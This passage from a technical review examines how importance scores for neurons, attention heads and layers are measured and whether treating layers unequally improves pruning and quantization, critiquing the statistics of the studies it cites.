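| 100 | 0.78 |

For larger groups the correlation stayed above 0.8. Mishra concludes that importance can't be localized to fewer than about 100 neurons.

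The figure of 100 probably says as much about the experiment as about the model. Suppose that every measurement has a random error of the same variance, and that neurons have independent effects, so that the variance of a group's effect grows in proportion to its size G. The expected correlation between the halves is then

r = Gs / (Gs + 1)

where s is the variance of one neuron's effect divided by the variance of the error. A correlation of 0.78 for groups of 100 requires s to be about 0.035. The formula then predicts 0.03 for single neurons, 0.10 for groups of three and 0.51 for groups of 30. The measured values are noisier than that, and the −0.37 is hard to explain except by chance, but the overall rise is similar.

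If this is roughly right, cutting the error variance to a quarter would make groups of 25 as reliable as groups of 100 are now. Using more text would reduce the sampling error, and running the models at higher precision than Mishra's 16 bits would reduce the rounding error.

### Effects that do not add up

Mishra also took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of removing each group with the sum of its members' separate effects. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which implied that removing any of them would lower the loss, but removing the group raised the loss in 45 cases (90%).

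For example, suppose two neurons each add 2 to the same value in the residual stream. The ideal value is 2.5, and the loss is the squared distance from it.

| Removed | Value | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 2.25 | |
| Either one | 2 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Both | 0 | 6.25 | +4 |

Each neuron looks harmful because the other already supplies nearly enough. The changes in loss from removing each neuron on its own add up to −4, but removing both raises the loss by 4.

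*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a group's effect equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger subset. The interaction in the example is 8. A group of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, so tiny interactions can together outweigh the single effects. If each neuron changes the loss by −0.00002, the single effects sum to −0.002. An average interaction of 0.00000045 per pair adds about 0.0022, which makes the total positive.

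However, Mishra's data don't prove that this is what happened. The sum of the single effects was typically about ten times as large as the group's effect. If the single effects cancelled, as Mishra says, their sum would be close to zero. Random errors can't explain the result either, since they would make about half the sums positive.

A small constant bias could explain the gap between the sums and the group measurements. If every measurement were 0.00002 too low, a fifth of the measurement floor, each sum of 100 measurements would be 0.002 too low, while each group measurement would be only 0.00002 too low. Mishra doesn't report whether the sham change moved the loss in a consistent direction, which would help to rule out a bias.

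Attention heads give clearer evidence because their effects are large enough to measure. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing eleven heads of GPT-2-small together lowered its preference for the right name on the Mary-and-John task by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). For a random set of eleven heads, the combined effect was roughly equal to the sum.

Even more oddly, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of some heads had a larger effect on the same task than replacing those of every head. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model with those from a different prompt lowered the right name's lead by 3.68, but replacing only those of the 26 heads known to carry out the task lowered it by about 4.7.

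A head's importance score also depends on the state of the rest of the model. Two standard ways to measure importance are to insert a head's output from an altered prompt into a normal run, and to insert its normal output into a run on the altered prompt. In GPT-2 small, the head rankings from these two methods had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered prompt only swapped the names, and 0.51 when it differed more. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15.

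### How can a few neurons still be catastrophic?

Qin and colleagues tested the same distilled 1.5B model and found that removing 23 neurons together raised its perplexity on WikiText-103 from 61 to about 1,280. This need not contradict Mishra's result, because the two experiments measured different things. Most of the "neurons" in Qin and colleagues' sets are outputs of W_down, not hidden units. Qin and colleagues also searched for the most extreme cases, whereas Mishra's figure of 0.000024 is a median. Mishra's fifty groups of 100 contain at most 2% of the model's neurons, so they could easily miss a few exceptional ones. Scoring neurons one at a time could also miss a set that damages the model only when removed together.

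Other results in Mishra's paper suggest that the top of the neuron ranking isn't noise. Mishra estimated neuron scores with attribution patching, which uses slopes of the loss to predict the effect of removing a neuron without actually removing it. On a sample of neurons from all parts of the ranking, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects of removal. No estimate could correlate that well if the measured effects were all noise. Removing the 1% of neurons with the highest scores raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 0.70, while removing random groups raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. Neuron scores therefore seem to identify a group that matters, even though they can't rank ordinary neurons.

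A single attention head is large enough to measure on its own. Removing the highest-scoring head from the distilled 1.5B model cut its accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%. Mishra draws no conclusion from this because the comparison used only three random heads per model, and removing just one of them from the 7B model lowered accuracy by 45 points.

### Is any importance specific to reasoning?

Developers who want to preserve a model's reasoning might protect the parts that matter for reasoning but not for other text. Mishra tried to find such parts by taking each attention head's importance on reasoning text and subtracting its importance on matched non-reasoning text. The resulting ranking differed from the ranking by general importance only about as much as two versions of it, computed on different halves of the data, differed from each other.

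Subtracting one noisy score from another increases the error. If a head scores 10 on reasoning and 9 on other text, each with an error of about 1, the difference is 1 with an error of about 1.4. When Mishra used shuffled reasoning text as the comparison instead, the scores became highly reproducible, but the most "reasoning-specific" heads still overlapped heavily with the heads that were most important in general.

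Neurons gave a similar result. Removing the top 1% by reasoning-specific score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, while removing the top 1% by general score raised it by 0.70. The general score also produced the larger increase at 5% (1.31 compared with 0.98) and 10% (1.68 compared with 1.47). The general score is therefore the better guide to which neurons to protect, although it has an advantage in this test because it ranks neurons by the same loss that the test measures. Finding out whether reasoning-specific neurons exist would also require measuring how much each removal raises the loss on other kinds of text, which Mishra doesn't report.

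### A reproducible score can still be wrong

Local scores are usually easier to reproduce than measured damage. *GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons by statistics of their activations. With a new sample from the same source of text, the median rank correlation with the old ranking was 0.98. It fell to 0.62 when the text changed from Wikipedia articles to the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Some neurons kept almost the same rank and others moved a long way. Checking the scores only on a second sample from the same source would therefore have made them look much more general than they are.

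Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, found that a local score was more reproducible than the damage it should predict. They removed the component of a head's output that lay along the head's own value vector for the current token. The local score, which measured how closely the output aligned with that value vector, had a correlation above 0.99 between two halves of the text. The correlation for the damage was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Pythia-410M and 0.42 in Pythia-160M.

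Unreliable damage limits how well any score can appear to predict it. The highest correlation one should expect is about

√(reliability of the damage × reliability of the score)

which is 0.65 for Pythia-160M. The measured correlation there was 0.15, and dividing by 0.65 gives 0.23 as a rough corrected value. Basavaraj and Kumar suggest treating damage as reliable if the two halves correlate at 0.6 or more, and drawing no conclusion from a weak correlation if they correlate below 0.3. The same caution applies to the weak correlations between local error and damage in other studies, especially those that used short test texts. Researchers could check this cheaply, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that those who search for the components behind a behaviour seldom report any uncertainty.

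### When perplexity and accuracy disagree

An importance score also depends on how damage is measured. Mishra argues that perplexity can hide damage to reasoning ability, and that at 7B it even indicates the opposite. The evidence is mixed, since perplexity clearly showed the damage in the distilled 1.5B model. Pruning that model by the answer score left the loss on reasoning tokens 3.18 higher than pruning by the reasoning score did, which makes perplexity 24 times higher.

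In the Qwen 7B model, the answer score did worse on accuracy, by 20.5 points, but better on loss, by 0.35. However, the interval for the accuracy difference includes zero. In the distilled 7B model, the answer score did slightly better on both measures.

The 7B results are also surprising because the reasoning score did worse on reasoning-token loss once 118 heads were removed, even though it is meant to select the heads whose removal raises that loss least. One explanation is that removing many heads together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The switch from averages to zeros may also have contributed.

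Perplexity and accuracy can disagree even without noise. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its choice a probability of 80%, and is right 80% of the time. Its average loss is 0.50 and its perplexity is 1.65. Another model is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99%. Its confident mistakes raise its loss to 0.70 and its perplexity to 2.01, even though it is more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

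Perplexity and accuracy agree more closely on some tests than on others. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu (2026) compressed Qwen3 and Gemma3 models by replacing weight matrices with products of thinner ones. The strength of the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

Xu notes that accuracy, unlike perplexity, depends only on which option scores highest. Xu also attributes the weak correlation on WinoGrande (0.45) to adversarial filtering, which removes questions with superficial clues. But HellaSwag was built with adversarial filtering too, and having only six tests makes it hard to tell which feature matters.

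*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found a similar split in models for financial tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text correctly ranked compression methods by how well the models classified documents, but not by how well they answered numerical questions. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but worse numerical results throughout. Pruning with Wanda preserved much of the models' classification performance but little of their ability to answer numerical questions.

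Multiple-choice accuracy can also fail to show damage that appears in perplexity, as happened with MMLU when Gromov and colleagues removed layers. Neither measure is reliable on its own, so it seems best to include at least one test that requires the model to write long answers.

### Necessity and plasticity

Researchers also use "importance" to decide which layers to fine-tune. Abbes and colleagues separate two quantities that this use tends to mix. For layer l,

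necessity = loss(model without layer l) − loss(model)

plasticity = ‖ΔWₗ‖

where ‖ΔWₗ‖ is the size of the change that fine-tuning makes to the layer's weights. Necessity is a form of output damage, while plasticity doesn't measure damage at all. They fine-tuned with LoRA on ten tasks, ranked the layers by both quantities and averaged the rank correlation over the tasks.

| Model | Correlation | Without the first layer | With full fine-tuning |
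|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.74 | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.01 | +0.05 | not tested |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.07 | +0.10 | not tested |
| Mamba-130M | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| Mamba-790M | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.41 |
| Mamba-2.8B | +0.28 | +0.29 | not tested |

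All eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters had negative correlations. Skipping the first layer did by far the most damage in most of them, while fine-tuning mainly changed layers near the end. Among the models without attention, all four Mamba models and RWKV6-3B (+0.54) had positive correlations, but Falcon-Mamba-7B had a correlation of −0.02.

The contrast is convincing as a pattern, but most of the correlations are weak. Two unrelated rankings of 36 layers often have correlations as large as ±0.3 by chance. Averaging over ten tasks helps only partly, because the tasks share the same layers. The agreement in Mamba is also loose. In Mamba-790M, none of the five layers that typically ranked highest for necessity were among the five that typically ranked highest for plasticity.

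### Do the opposite rankings survive the controls?

The first layer is only part of the explanation. It accounted for 62% of total necessity in the transformers and 19% in the Mamba models, but leaving it out only changed the average for the eight smaller transformers from −0.39 to −0.35.

LoRA isn't the cause either. Abbes and colleagues repeated the measurement on 13 models with full fine-tuning, which lets every weight change freely, and the sign of the correlation stayed the same in all 13. Dividing each change by the size of the original weights made little difference. This step keeps layers with larger weights from automatically seeming more plastic.

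Another control compared attention parts only with each other, and feed-forward parts only with each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, necessity and plasticity were still negatively correlated (−0.58 and −0.27), which supports the finding that they are opposed. In Qwen3-8B, the correlations were −0.07 and +0.15, so the opposition largely disappeared.

Zamba2-2.7B mixes nine blocks that contain attention with 45 Mamba blocks, so the two types can be compared within one model. The attention blocks make up 17% of the layers. They received 36% of the changes from LoRA but accounted for only 10% of the necessity. This result comes from only one model, but comparing blocks within it avoids the many other differences between separately trained models.

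Abbes and colleagues suggest that removing early layers does more damage because everything later builds on them, while changes to late layers affect the output directly and disturb less of the existing computation. They think the first layer is less special in Mamba because a Mamba layer also reads the current token through a learned gate.

The paper proves a bound that supports this account for transformers, but the bound requires the first layer's contribution to be very large. One example is a 32-layer model in which each layer can add at most 10% to an error and 80% of the fine-tuning changes fall in the second half. For this model, the bound guarantees a separation only if the first layer adds at least 169 times as much to the residual stream as any later layer.

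The account doesn't fully explain why the effect fades in large models. In Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning also changed some early layers strongly, which would weaken the opposition. But in Llama-3.1-70B, the changes were still mostly in layers near the end, yet the correlation was zero.

### Where fine-tuning causes forgetting

Abbes and colleagues then tested whether plasticity predicts forgetting:

1. Choose the most plastic or the least plastic layers for task A, usually six.
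2. Fine-tune only those layers on task A and measure perplexity on it.
3. Fine-tune the same layers on task B.
4. Measure perplexity on task A again and divide it by the earlier value.

In five transformers, perplexity on task A rose 3.24-fold on average with the most plastic layers and 2.33-fold with the least plastic. In the models without attention, the increases were 2.11-fold and 2.00-fold, a difference that chance could easily explain. Abbes and colleagues conclude that successive tasks overwrite each other in the late layers of transformers.

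But the ratio exaggerates the difference, because training the most plastic layers also taught the models task A better. Perplexity before task B averaged 1.71 with the most plastic layers and 2.00 with the least plastic. Multiplying each starting value by its ratio gives final perplexities of about 5.5 and 4.7, a much smaller relative difference than between the ratios. Most of this difference comes from Qwen3-0.6B, where perplexity rose 6.83-fold with the most plastic layers. In the other four transformers, the same rough calculation gives average final perplexities of 4.6 and 4.5. Training the most plastic layers causes more forgetting in transformers, but most of these models end up about as good at task A as they do with the least plastic layers.

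The relationship between plasticity and forgetting also varied a lot among individual Mamba models. In Mamba-370M, the most plastic layers forgot about twice as much as the least plastic (2.93 versus 1.48), but in Mamba-2.8B they forgot less (2.68 versus 3.45). The sign of the correlation therefore doesn't reliably predict forgetting in any one model.

A layer with high plasticity isn't necessarily a good one to train. When Abbes and colleagues judged six smaller transformers by each task's own measure, such as accuracy, training the most plastic layers beat training the least plastic on only about a quarter of tasks. When they used perplexity instead, training the most plastic layers did better in nine of ten transformers on a test of long documents, but in only three on a reading test. Choosing layers by necessity reversed this pattern, doing better in two transformers on the long documents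 and in nine on the reading test.

### What to report with a score

Anyone who publishes an importance score should state:

- the approximation, such as zeroing, averaging, skipping or rounding to a given number of bits, and whether the final model will use the same one
- the data, including the source and amount of text and how well the ranking repeats on a second sample and on a different source
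- the tokens on which the damage was scored, such as the prompt, the reasoning or the answer
- the size of the unit, and whether the researchers removed units singly or together
- the metric, and for accuracy, whether the model chose among options or wrote out its answer

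## Does treating layers unequally improve pruning and quantization?

Treating layers unequally helps mainly when compression is heavy. In one comparison on Llama-2-7B, pruning layers unequally instead of equally lowered perplexity from 80 to 24 when 70% of the weights were removed, but only from 6.92 to 6.81 when 50% were removed. Quantization follows a similar pattern, although a small number of extra bits can help more when spread over all layers than when concentrated in a few.

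### Splitting a fixed number of bits

Suppose a developer has room for an average of 4 bits per weight. Malinovskii and colleagues use their sensitivity coefficients to choose how many bits each weight matrix gets:

minimize Σₗ αₗtₗ²(bₗ), subject to Σₗ bₗdₗ ≤ bd

Here bₗ is the bit-width of matrix l, dₗ is its number of weights, tₗ²(bₗ) is its squared relative error at that bit-width, b is the average bit-width allowed and d is the total number of weights. TARDIS solves a similar problem when it divides the coverage of its straight lines among layers. In pruning, the budget is the number of surviving weights rather than bits. Removing whole layers is the extreme case, in which some layers keep no weights.

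Suppose the two layers with coefficients of 40 and 4 are the same size. Quantizing Gaussian weights gives a squared relative error of about 0.0345 with 3 bits per weight, 0.0095 with 4 and 0.0025 with 5.

| Bits for the two layers | Rise from the first layer | Rise from the second layer | Total rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
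| 3 and 5 | 1.38 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

Moving one bit to the sensitive layer lowers the error by 0.18, while moving it the wrong way raises the error by 0.97, so a bad ranking of layers can increase the error much more than a good one reduces it.

Going from 4 bits to 3 adds 0.025 to a layer's squared error, while going from 4 to 5 removes only 0.007. Moving a bit from one layer to another of equal size therefore helps only if the second layer's coefficient is more than about 3.6 times the first's (0.025 / 0.007). If the coefficients of a model's layers differ by less than that, giving every layer the same number of bits is best.

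Llama 3.1 8B has 224 weight matrices in its layers, so with four possible bit-widths there are 4²²⁴ combinations. The search is still easy if the total damage is the sum of the damage from quantizing each matrix. *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) calls this case a multiple-choice knapsack problem, which here means choosing one bit-width for each matrix without exceeding a total limit. Malinovskii and colleagues solve it in seconds with standard software.

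### Dynamic HIGGS on Llama 3.1 8B

Malinovskii and colleagues call their method with unequal bit-widths dynamic HIGGS. The table compares it with a uniform version that uses similar rounding levels.

| Version | Average bits | Perplexity | MMLU | Average of five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 5.61 | 65.4% | 69.3% |
| Uniform | 3.25 | 7.11 | 57.6% | 65.3% |
| Dynamic | 3.25 | 6.39 | 61.6% | 66.7% |
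| Uniform | 4.26 | 5.91 | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| Dynamic | 4.25 | 5.83 | 64.1% | 68.7% |

Unequal bit-widths avoided 48% of the rise in perplexity at 3.25 bits, but only 26% at 4.25 bits. At 4.25 bits, average accuracy on the five other tests was also slightly lower than with uniform rounding.

The gain shrinks partly because there is less damage left to avoid. In the two-layer example, giving each layer one more bit would cut every squared error to about a quarter, and the saving would fall from 0.18 to about 0.05. This explains why the absolute gain is smaller, but not why the percentage gain is. A likely reason for the smaller percentage is that dynamic HIGGS could choose only 2, 3, 4 or 8 bits. Raising a matrix from 4 bits to 8 removes nearly all its damage but uses four more bits per weight, whereas a 5-bit option would remove about three quarters of the damage with only one more.

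Better rounding levels also produced much of the gain without ranking layers. When Malinovskii and colleagues rounded weights in groups of four instead of two, perplexity with every layer at 3.25 bits per weight fell from 7.11 to 6.64. However, groups of four need a lookup table too large for the fast GPU software they used.

### Does the bit-width matter more than the layer?

HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role*, conclude that bit-width matters more than layer identity "by orders of magnitude". This claim is about a sensitivity score for the query, key and value matrices, not measured perplexity. The score multiplies a layer's squared weight error by the curvature of a loss that measures changes in the attention part. In every layer they scored, going from 4 bits to 3 multiplied the score by about 5, and going from 3 to 2 multiplied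 it by another 5 to 7.

Layers can differ in sensitivity even when the factor is constant. The curvature differed 41-fold between layers in GPT-2 and 135-fold in Mistral-7B, which is more than the 25- to 35-fold effect of going from 4 bits to 2. The linearity theorem also predicts a constant factor, so the result is compatible with large gains from unequal treatment.

In the same paper, HosseinpourFardi and colleagues report one such gain from rounding only these attention matrices in Mistral-7B. At an average of 3 bits, perplexity was 8.74 with equal bit-widths and 5.23 with unequal ones, compared with 4.82 for the original model. At an average of exactly 4 bits, their method gave every layer 4 bits, so the result was the same as with equal bit-widths.

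On GPT-2, however, unequal bit-widths raised perplexity at an average of 3 bits from 38.3 to 86.4. Any unequal split with that average has to leave some layer with 2 bits, and 2-bit rounding can do severe damage. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues also tried choosing bit-widths by measuring how much quantizing each layer alone damaged the output, but perplexity was still 45.4. A poor score for layer importance therefore can't be the only problem. The damage from quantizing several layers together must have differed from the sum of their separate effects. It is unclear why Mistral-7B didn't degrade as badly under the same constraint.

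They then quantized all seven types of matrix in Mistral-7B's layers, with a minimum of 3 bits. A simple alternative to the curvature score assigned bits by matrix type alone, with more for the two matrices that feed each neuron and fewer for W_down.

| Average bits | Uniform | Curvature score | Matrix type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 9.71 | 9.71 | 9.71 |
| 3.5 | not possible | 7.51 | 7.88 |
| 4.0 | 6.94 | not reported | not reported |
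| 4.5 | not possible | 7.16 | 6.93 |

At 4.5 bits, the better of the two rules only tied with uniform 4-bit rounding, so the extra half bit didn't help. Again, the method offered no bit-width between 4 and 8. At 3.5 bits, both rules beat 8.2, the geometric midpoint between the uniform results at 3 and 4 bits, so unequal treatment was useful for reaching a size that uniform rounding can't. These are single runs on 32 short passages, so the small differences may not be reliable.

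An earlier run without the 3-bit minimum shows why one should check such choices on the whole model. The method gave 2 bits to six of the seven matrices in the first layer, and rounding left their weights further from the originals than setting them all to zero would have. Perplexity was still only 7.37. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues then adjusted the layer to reproduce its own attention behaviour better. The local objective improved 4.6-fold, but perplexity rose to 240.

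### Finer scales for every layer

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested whether a few layers cause most of the accuracy loss from quantization. They rounded nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits, raised one layer at a time to 8 bits, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned on 22 tasks. In eight of the models, recovering 75% of the loss took roughly half the layers. In Qwen3-8B, three layers recovered almost all of it.

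They next compared two ways to use an extra 0.146 bits per weight. The first gave every group of 128 weights its own rounding scale, instead of one scale per matrix row. The second gave 8 bits to the layers that had recovered the most accuracy. The table shows the percentage of the loss that each option recovered in six of the eight models they could compare.

| Model | Finer scales everywhere | 8 bits for the best layers |
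|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 73% | 52% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33% | 5% |

Finer scales worked better than protecting whole layers in all eight models, even though Hu and Ramachandran had picked the best layers using the same test questions. This is good evidence against protecting a few whole layers at 8 bits, but weaker evidence against treating layers unequally in general, because the budget was only enough to keep about 1.2 layers of a 32-layer model at 8 bits, and about 0.6 of a layer in Llama-3.2-1B.

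With a 5-bit option, the same budget would have covered four times as many layers and removed about three quarters of the squared error in each. In Qwen3-8B, it would have covered all three critical layers and might have recovered about as much as the finer scales did. Hu and Ramachandran also started from very coarse rounding, with one scale for thousands of weights, which left a lot of damage that was easy to repair. They didn't test whether unequal bit-widths still help once every layer has finer scales.

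### Pruning by outliers

Wanda normally removes the same share of weights from every layer, as does SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights. An older alternative ranks all the weights in the network together and removes the lowest, so the share removed can differ between layers. *Maximum Redundancy Pruning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that at 70% sparsity (the share of weights removed), this ranking gave Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5,016, compared with 80 for equal shares.

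In 2023, Yin and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule called OWL ("outlier weighed layerwise sparsity"). As Gao and colleagues describe it, OWL computes Wanda's score for each weight and counts the weights that score more than, for example, five times their layer's average. It then removes fewer weights from layers with more of these outliers.

Gao and colleagues' own method uses the same count but repeats it during pruning. For Llama-2-7B, it first removes half the weights in each layer. It then removes a few more from the layer with the smallest share of outliers, recounts, and repeats this until it reaches the target. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-2-7B after pruning with Wanda, compared with 5.47 before pruning.

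| Weights removed | Equal shares | OWL | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.58 |
| 30% | 5.74 | 5.76 | 5.73 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 6.10 | 6.04 |
| 50% | 6.92 | 6.86 | 6.81 |
| 60% | 10.78 | 9.19 | 9.13 |
| 70% | 80.40 | 30.47 | 23.54 |

At up to 50% pruning, the choice of rule hardly matters. At 70% it matters a lot, but even the best rule leaves the model badly damaged. With that rule, average accuracy on seven tests was 46%, compared with 63% before pruning and 37% when every layer was pruned equally.

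Gao and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly, by pruning one layer at a time. At 70% sparsity with Wanda, pruning a single layer of Llama-2-7B raised perplexity by 0.04 to 0.55, and layers near both ends tended to be the most sensitive. Pruning all 32 layers together raised perplexity by 75, more than four times the total if every layer had the largest single-layer effect (32 × 0.55 = 17.6). Adding up separately measured effects would therefore badly underestimate the damage from pruning the layers together.

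The ranking of the layers also depends on the pruning method. Switching from Wanda to removing the smallest weights reversed about 21% of the comparisons between layers. Still, when Gao and colleagues pruned with Wanda using shares they had computed for other pruning methods, perplexity was 26 to 27, much closer to the best result than to the 80 from equal shares.

### Pruning by Shapley values

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, decide how much of each layer to prune from its Shapley value, which is its average contribution to different combinations of layers. They score each combination as 1 divided by its perplexity. To limit the number of combinations, they vary only a layer and its nearest neighbours, up to seven layers in all, and leave the rest in place. Like those of Zhang and colleagues, the resulting estimates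 can miss redundancy between distant layers.

If φₗ is the Shapley value of layer l and ρ is the target sparsity, the layer's own sparsity is

ρₗ = ρ − aₗ + average of a, with aₗ = 2λ(φₗ − φ_min) / (φ_max − φ_min)

where λ limits how far the layers can differ. With a target of 70%, λ = 0.1 and three layers with values of 1, 2 and 5, the layers lose 78.3%, 73.3% and 58.3% of their weights. If one layer's value is far above all the others, as a cornerstone layer's can be, the formula protects that layer and treats the rest almost equally.

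At 70% sparsity, replacing equal layer shares with Shapley-based ones lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 57.2 to 29.6 with Wanda and from 17.9 to 14.8 with SparseGPT. SparseGPT with equal shares (17.9) still did better than Wanda with Shapley-based shares (29.6). At 50% sparsity, Shapley-based shares made the Wanda result slightly worse (6.80 compared with 6.77) and raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B with SparseGPT from 12.1 to 13.0, so treating layers unequally can hurt at mild compression.

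### Should the early layers lose least?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (ICML 2025), set each layer's sparsity without scoring the layers individually. They argue that errors from early layers accumulate on the way to the output, so sparsity should rise by the same amount from each layer to the next. With four layers, an average target of 70% and steps of 4 points, the layers lose 64%, 68%, 72% and 76% of their weights. Only the step size has to be chosen, and a few trials are enough to find a good one.

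On Llama-2-7B at 70% sparsity with Wanda, the rule lowered perplexity by 52.1 and raised average accuracy by 10.5 points compared with pruning every layer equally. It also beat AlphaPruning, which decides how much to prune from the shape of each weight matrix's spectrum, by 6.7 in perplexity and 2.5 points in accuracy.

The theory behind the rule is weaker than these results. Huang and colleagues prove that a larger error in one layer raises a lower limit on the error in the next, but the error itself can stay well above that limit and need not rise with it. The proof relies on the inequality

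‖AB‖² ≥ σ²‖B‖²

where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of A, the least by which A stretches any direction that it doesn't flatten to zero. They state this for any two matrices, but it fails if A flattens B. For example, with A = (1, 0) and B the column (0, 1), the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. When A flattens nothing, the inequality holds, but σ can be so small that the limit says almost nothing.

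The proof also drops the term that measures whether new and inherited errors point in opposite directions, but Chen and colleagues found that the corresponding term was large in Qwen3-32B.

Jing and colleagues tested how errors spread by adding random noise to the residual stream after one layer of Llama-2-7B. When the noise was 1% of the stream's size, later layers amplified it if it was added after an early layer and mostly shrank it if it was added after a middle or late one. This supports protecting early layers but not increasing sparsity steadily with depth, because layers only a few positions apart could respond quite differently.

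With noise of 0.01%, the relative error grew wherever it started. Jing and colleagues conclude that models absorb only large errors. Numerical rounding could produce a similar result, since it sets a minimum on the measured difference and would make very small errors seem to grow. They think the smooth change between the two cases rules this out, but rounding would also produce a smooth change.

They then used the 1% measurements to adjust the shares from OWL and AlphaPruning, removing less from layers whose errors grow and more from layers whose errors shrink. At 70% sparsity, this lowered perplexity by a further 7.1% and raised accuracy by 1.0%. They chose the strength of the adjustment by WikiText-2 perplexity, so the improvement in perplexity may look larger than it would on other text.

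Other evidence suggests that the last layers need protection too. When Gao and colleagues pruned single layers of Llama-2-7B with Wanda, average accuracy fell by 2.15 points for the last layer but only 0.18 for the first. But Huang and colleagues' rule removes the most weights from the last layer. Papers report large gains at 70% from quite different rules, so many unequal splits seem to beat equal shares there. The success of one rule therefore doesn't prove its explanation.

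### PALS and its unusual baseline

Jamshidi and Shvets (2026), in *PALS*, measure how large the values inside each layer are, using their 99th percentile on 128 text samples. They remove fewer weights from layers where this percentile is high. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would remove more weights from those layers.) Each layer's sparsity can differ from the target by at most 5 percentage points. They report the following perplexities at 50% sparsity.

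| Model | Original | Equal shares | PALS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.33 | 12.92 | 10.96 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.46 | 10.48 | 10.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.74 | 6.31 | 6.31 |

The Llama-2-7B results are averages of eight runs with equal shares and nine with PALS, and the difference is much larger than chance would explain. Average accuracy on four tests rose by only one point, from 63.8% to 64.8%. The method had almost no effect on the other two models.

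The gain on Llama-2-7B is hard to trust, however. For the same model, pruning method and sparsity, but with equal shares, Gao and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.92 and Sun and colleagues report 6.77, both far better than PALS's improved result of 10.96. PALS's version of Wanda may rank all the weights in a layer together, whereas Wanda normally ranks them within each row of a matrix. In that case, the unequal shares may mostly fix a problem that ordinary Wanda doesn't have.

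Jamshidi and Shvets regard the failure of gradients as their most striking result. Setting the shares by gradient size gave a perplexity of 47.3, compared with 24.4 for random shares. Gradients are a questionable guide here because they are close to zero near the end of training.

But slopes can't easily explain a perplexity of 47. As described, no layer in these tests lost more than 55% of its weights, while Gao and colleagues removed 60% from every layer and got a perplexity of 10.8. The perplexity from random shares is also too high for this much pruning, so both results probably reflect a flaw in the implementation. Each also comes from a single run, so the experiment is weak evidence that gradients do worse than random shares.

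Its warning about large differences between layers is more plausible. Perplexity rose to 31.6 when layers could differ from the target by up to 20 points, and to 67.2 with no limit. These results are consistent with the collapse caused by ranking all weights together, and with the damage that a few 2-bit layers did to GPT-2.

### When unequal treatment pays

Treating layers unequally starts to help Wanda pruning somewhere between 50% and 60% sparsity on Llama-2-7B. For quantization, the benefit is clearest below about 4 bits. The threshold surely varies, since Zhou and colleagues found that models rounded to the same bit-width ranged from nearly intact to severely damaged, depending on their size, the method and the task.

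At a given sparsity, pruning damages larger models less, so they have less to gain from treating layers unequally. At 70% sparsity, Gao and colleagues' method lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-70B from 10.6 to 8.6, a much smaller drop than for the 7B model. The method also helped a newer model, Llama-3-8B, cutting its perplexity from 122 to 63 at the same sparsity, although Jamshidi and Shvets suggest that this model's layers may be too similar for unequal shares to help.

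A reliable score is harder to find. Three papers from 2026 disagree about which layers of Mistral-7B are most sensitive to rounding. *MXSens* measured the error at the model's final output and found the early layers most sensitive. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues' curvature score was highest in the final layers, and Hu and Ramachandran recovered the most accuracy from the last layer. The papers used different measures, and not all of them used the same version of the model, but a developer who followed one could protect the layers that another's results would suggest compressing most.

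It is also unclear how far layers can be scored separately. *FAMPWQ* (2026) reports that for two pairs of layers in LLaMA-7B, the damage from rounding both layers to 3 bits was within 0.1% of the sum of their separate effects. But *MixQuant* (Misra and Agrawal, 2026) found that a layer's sensitivity depends strongly on the bit-widths of the layers before it. Both findings can be true, because the pair tests did not round any other layers.

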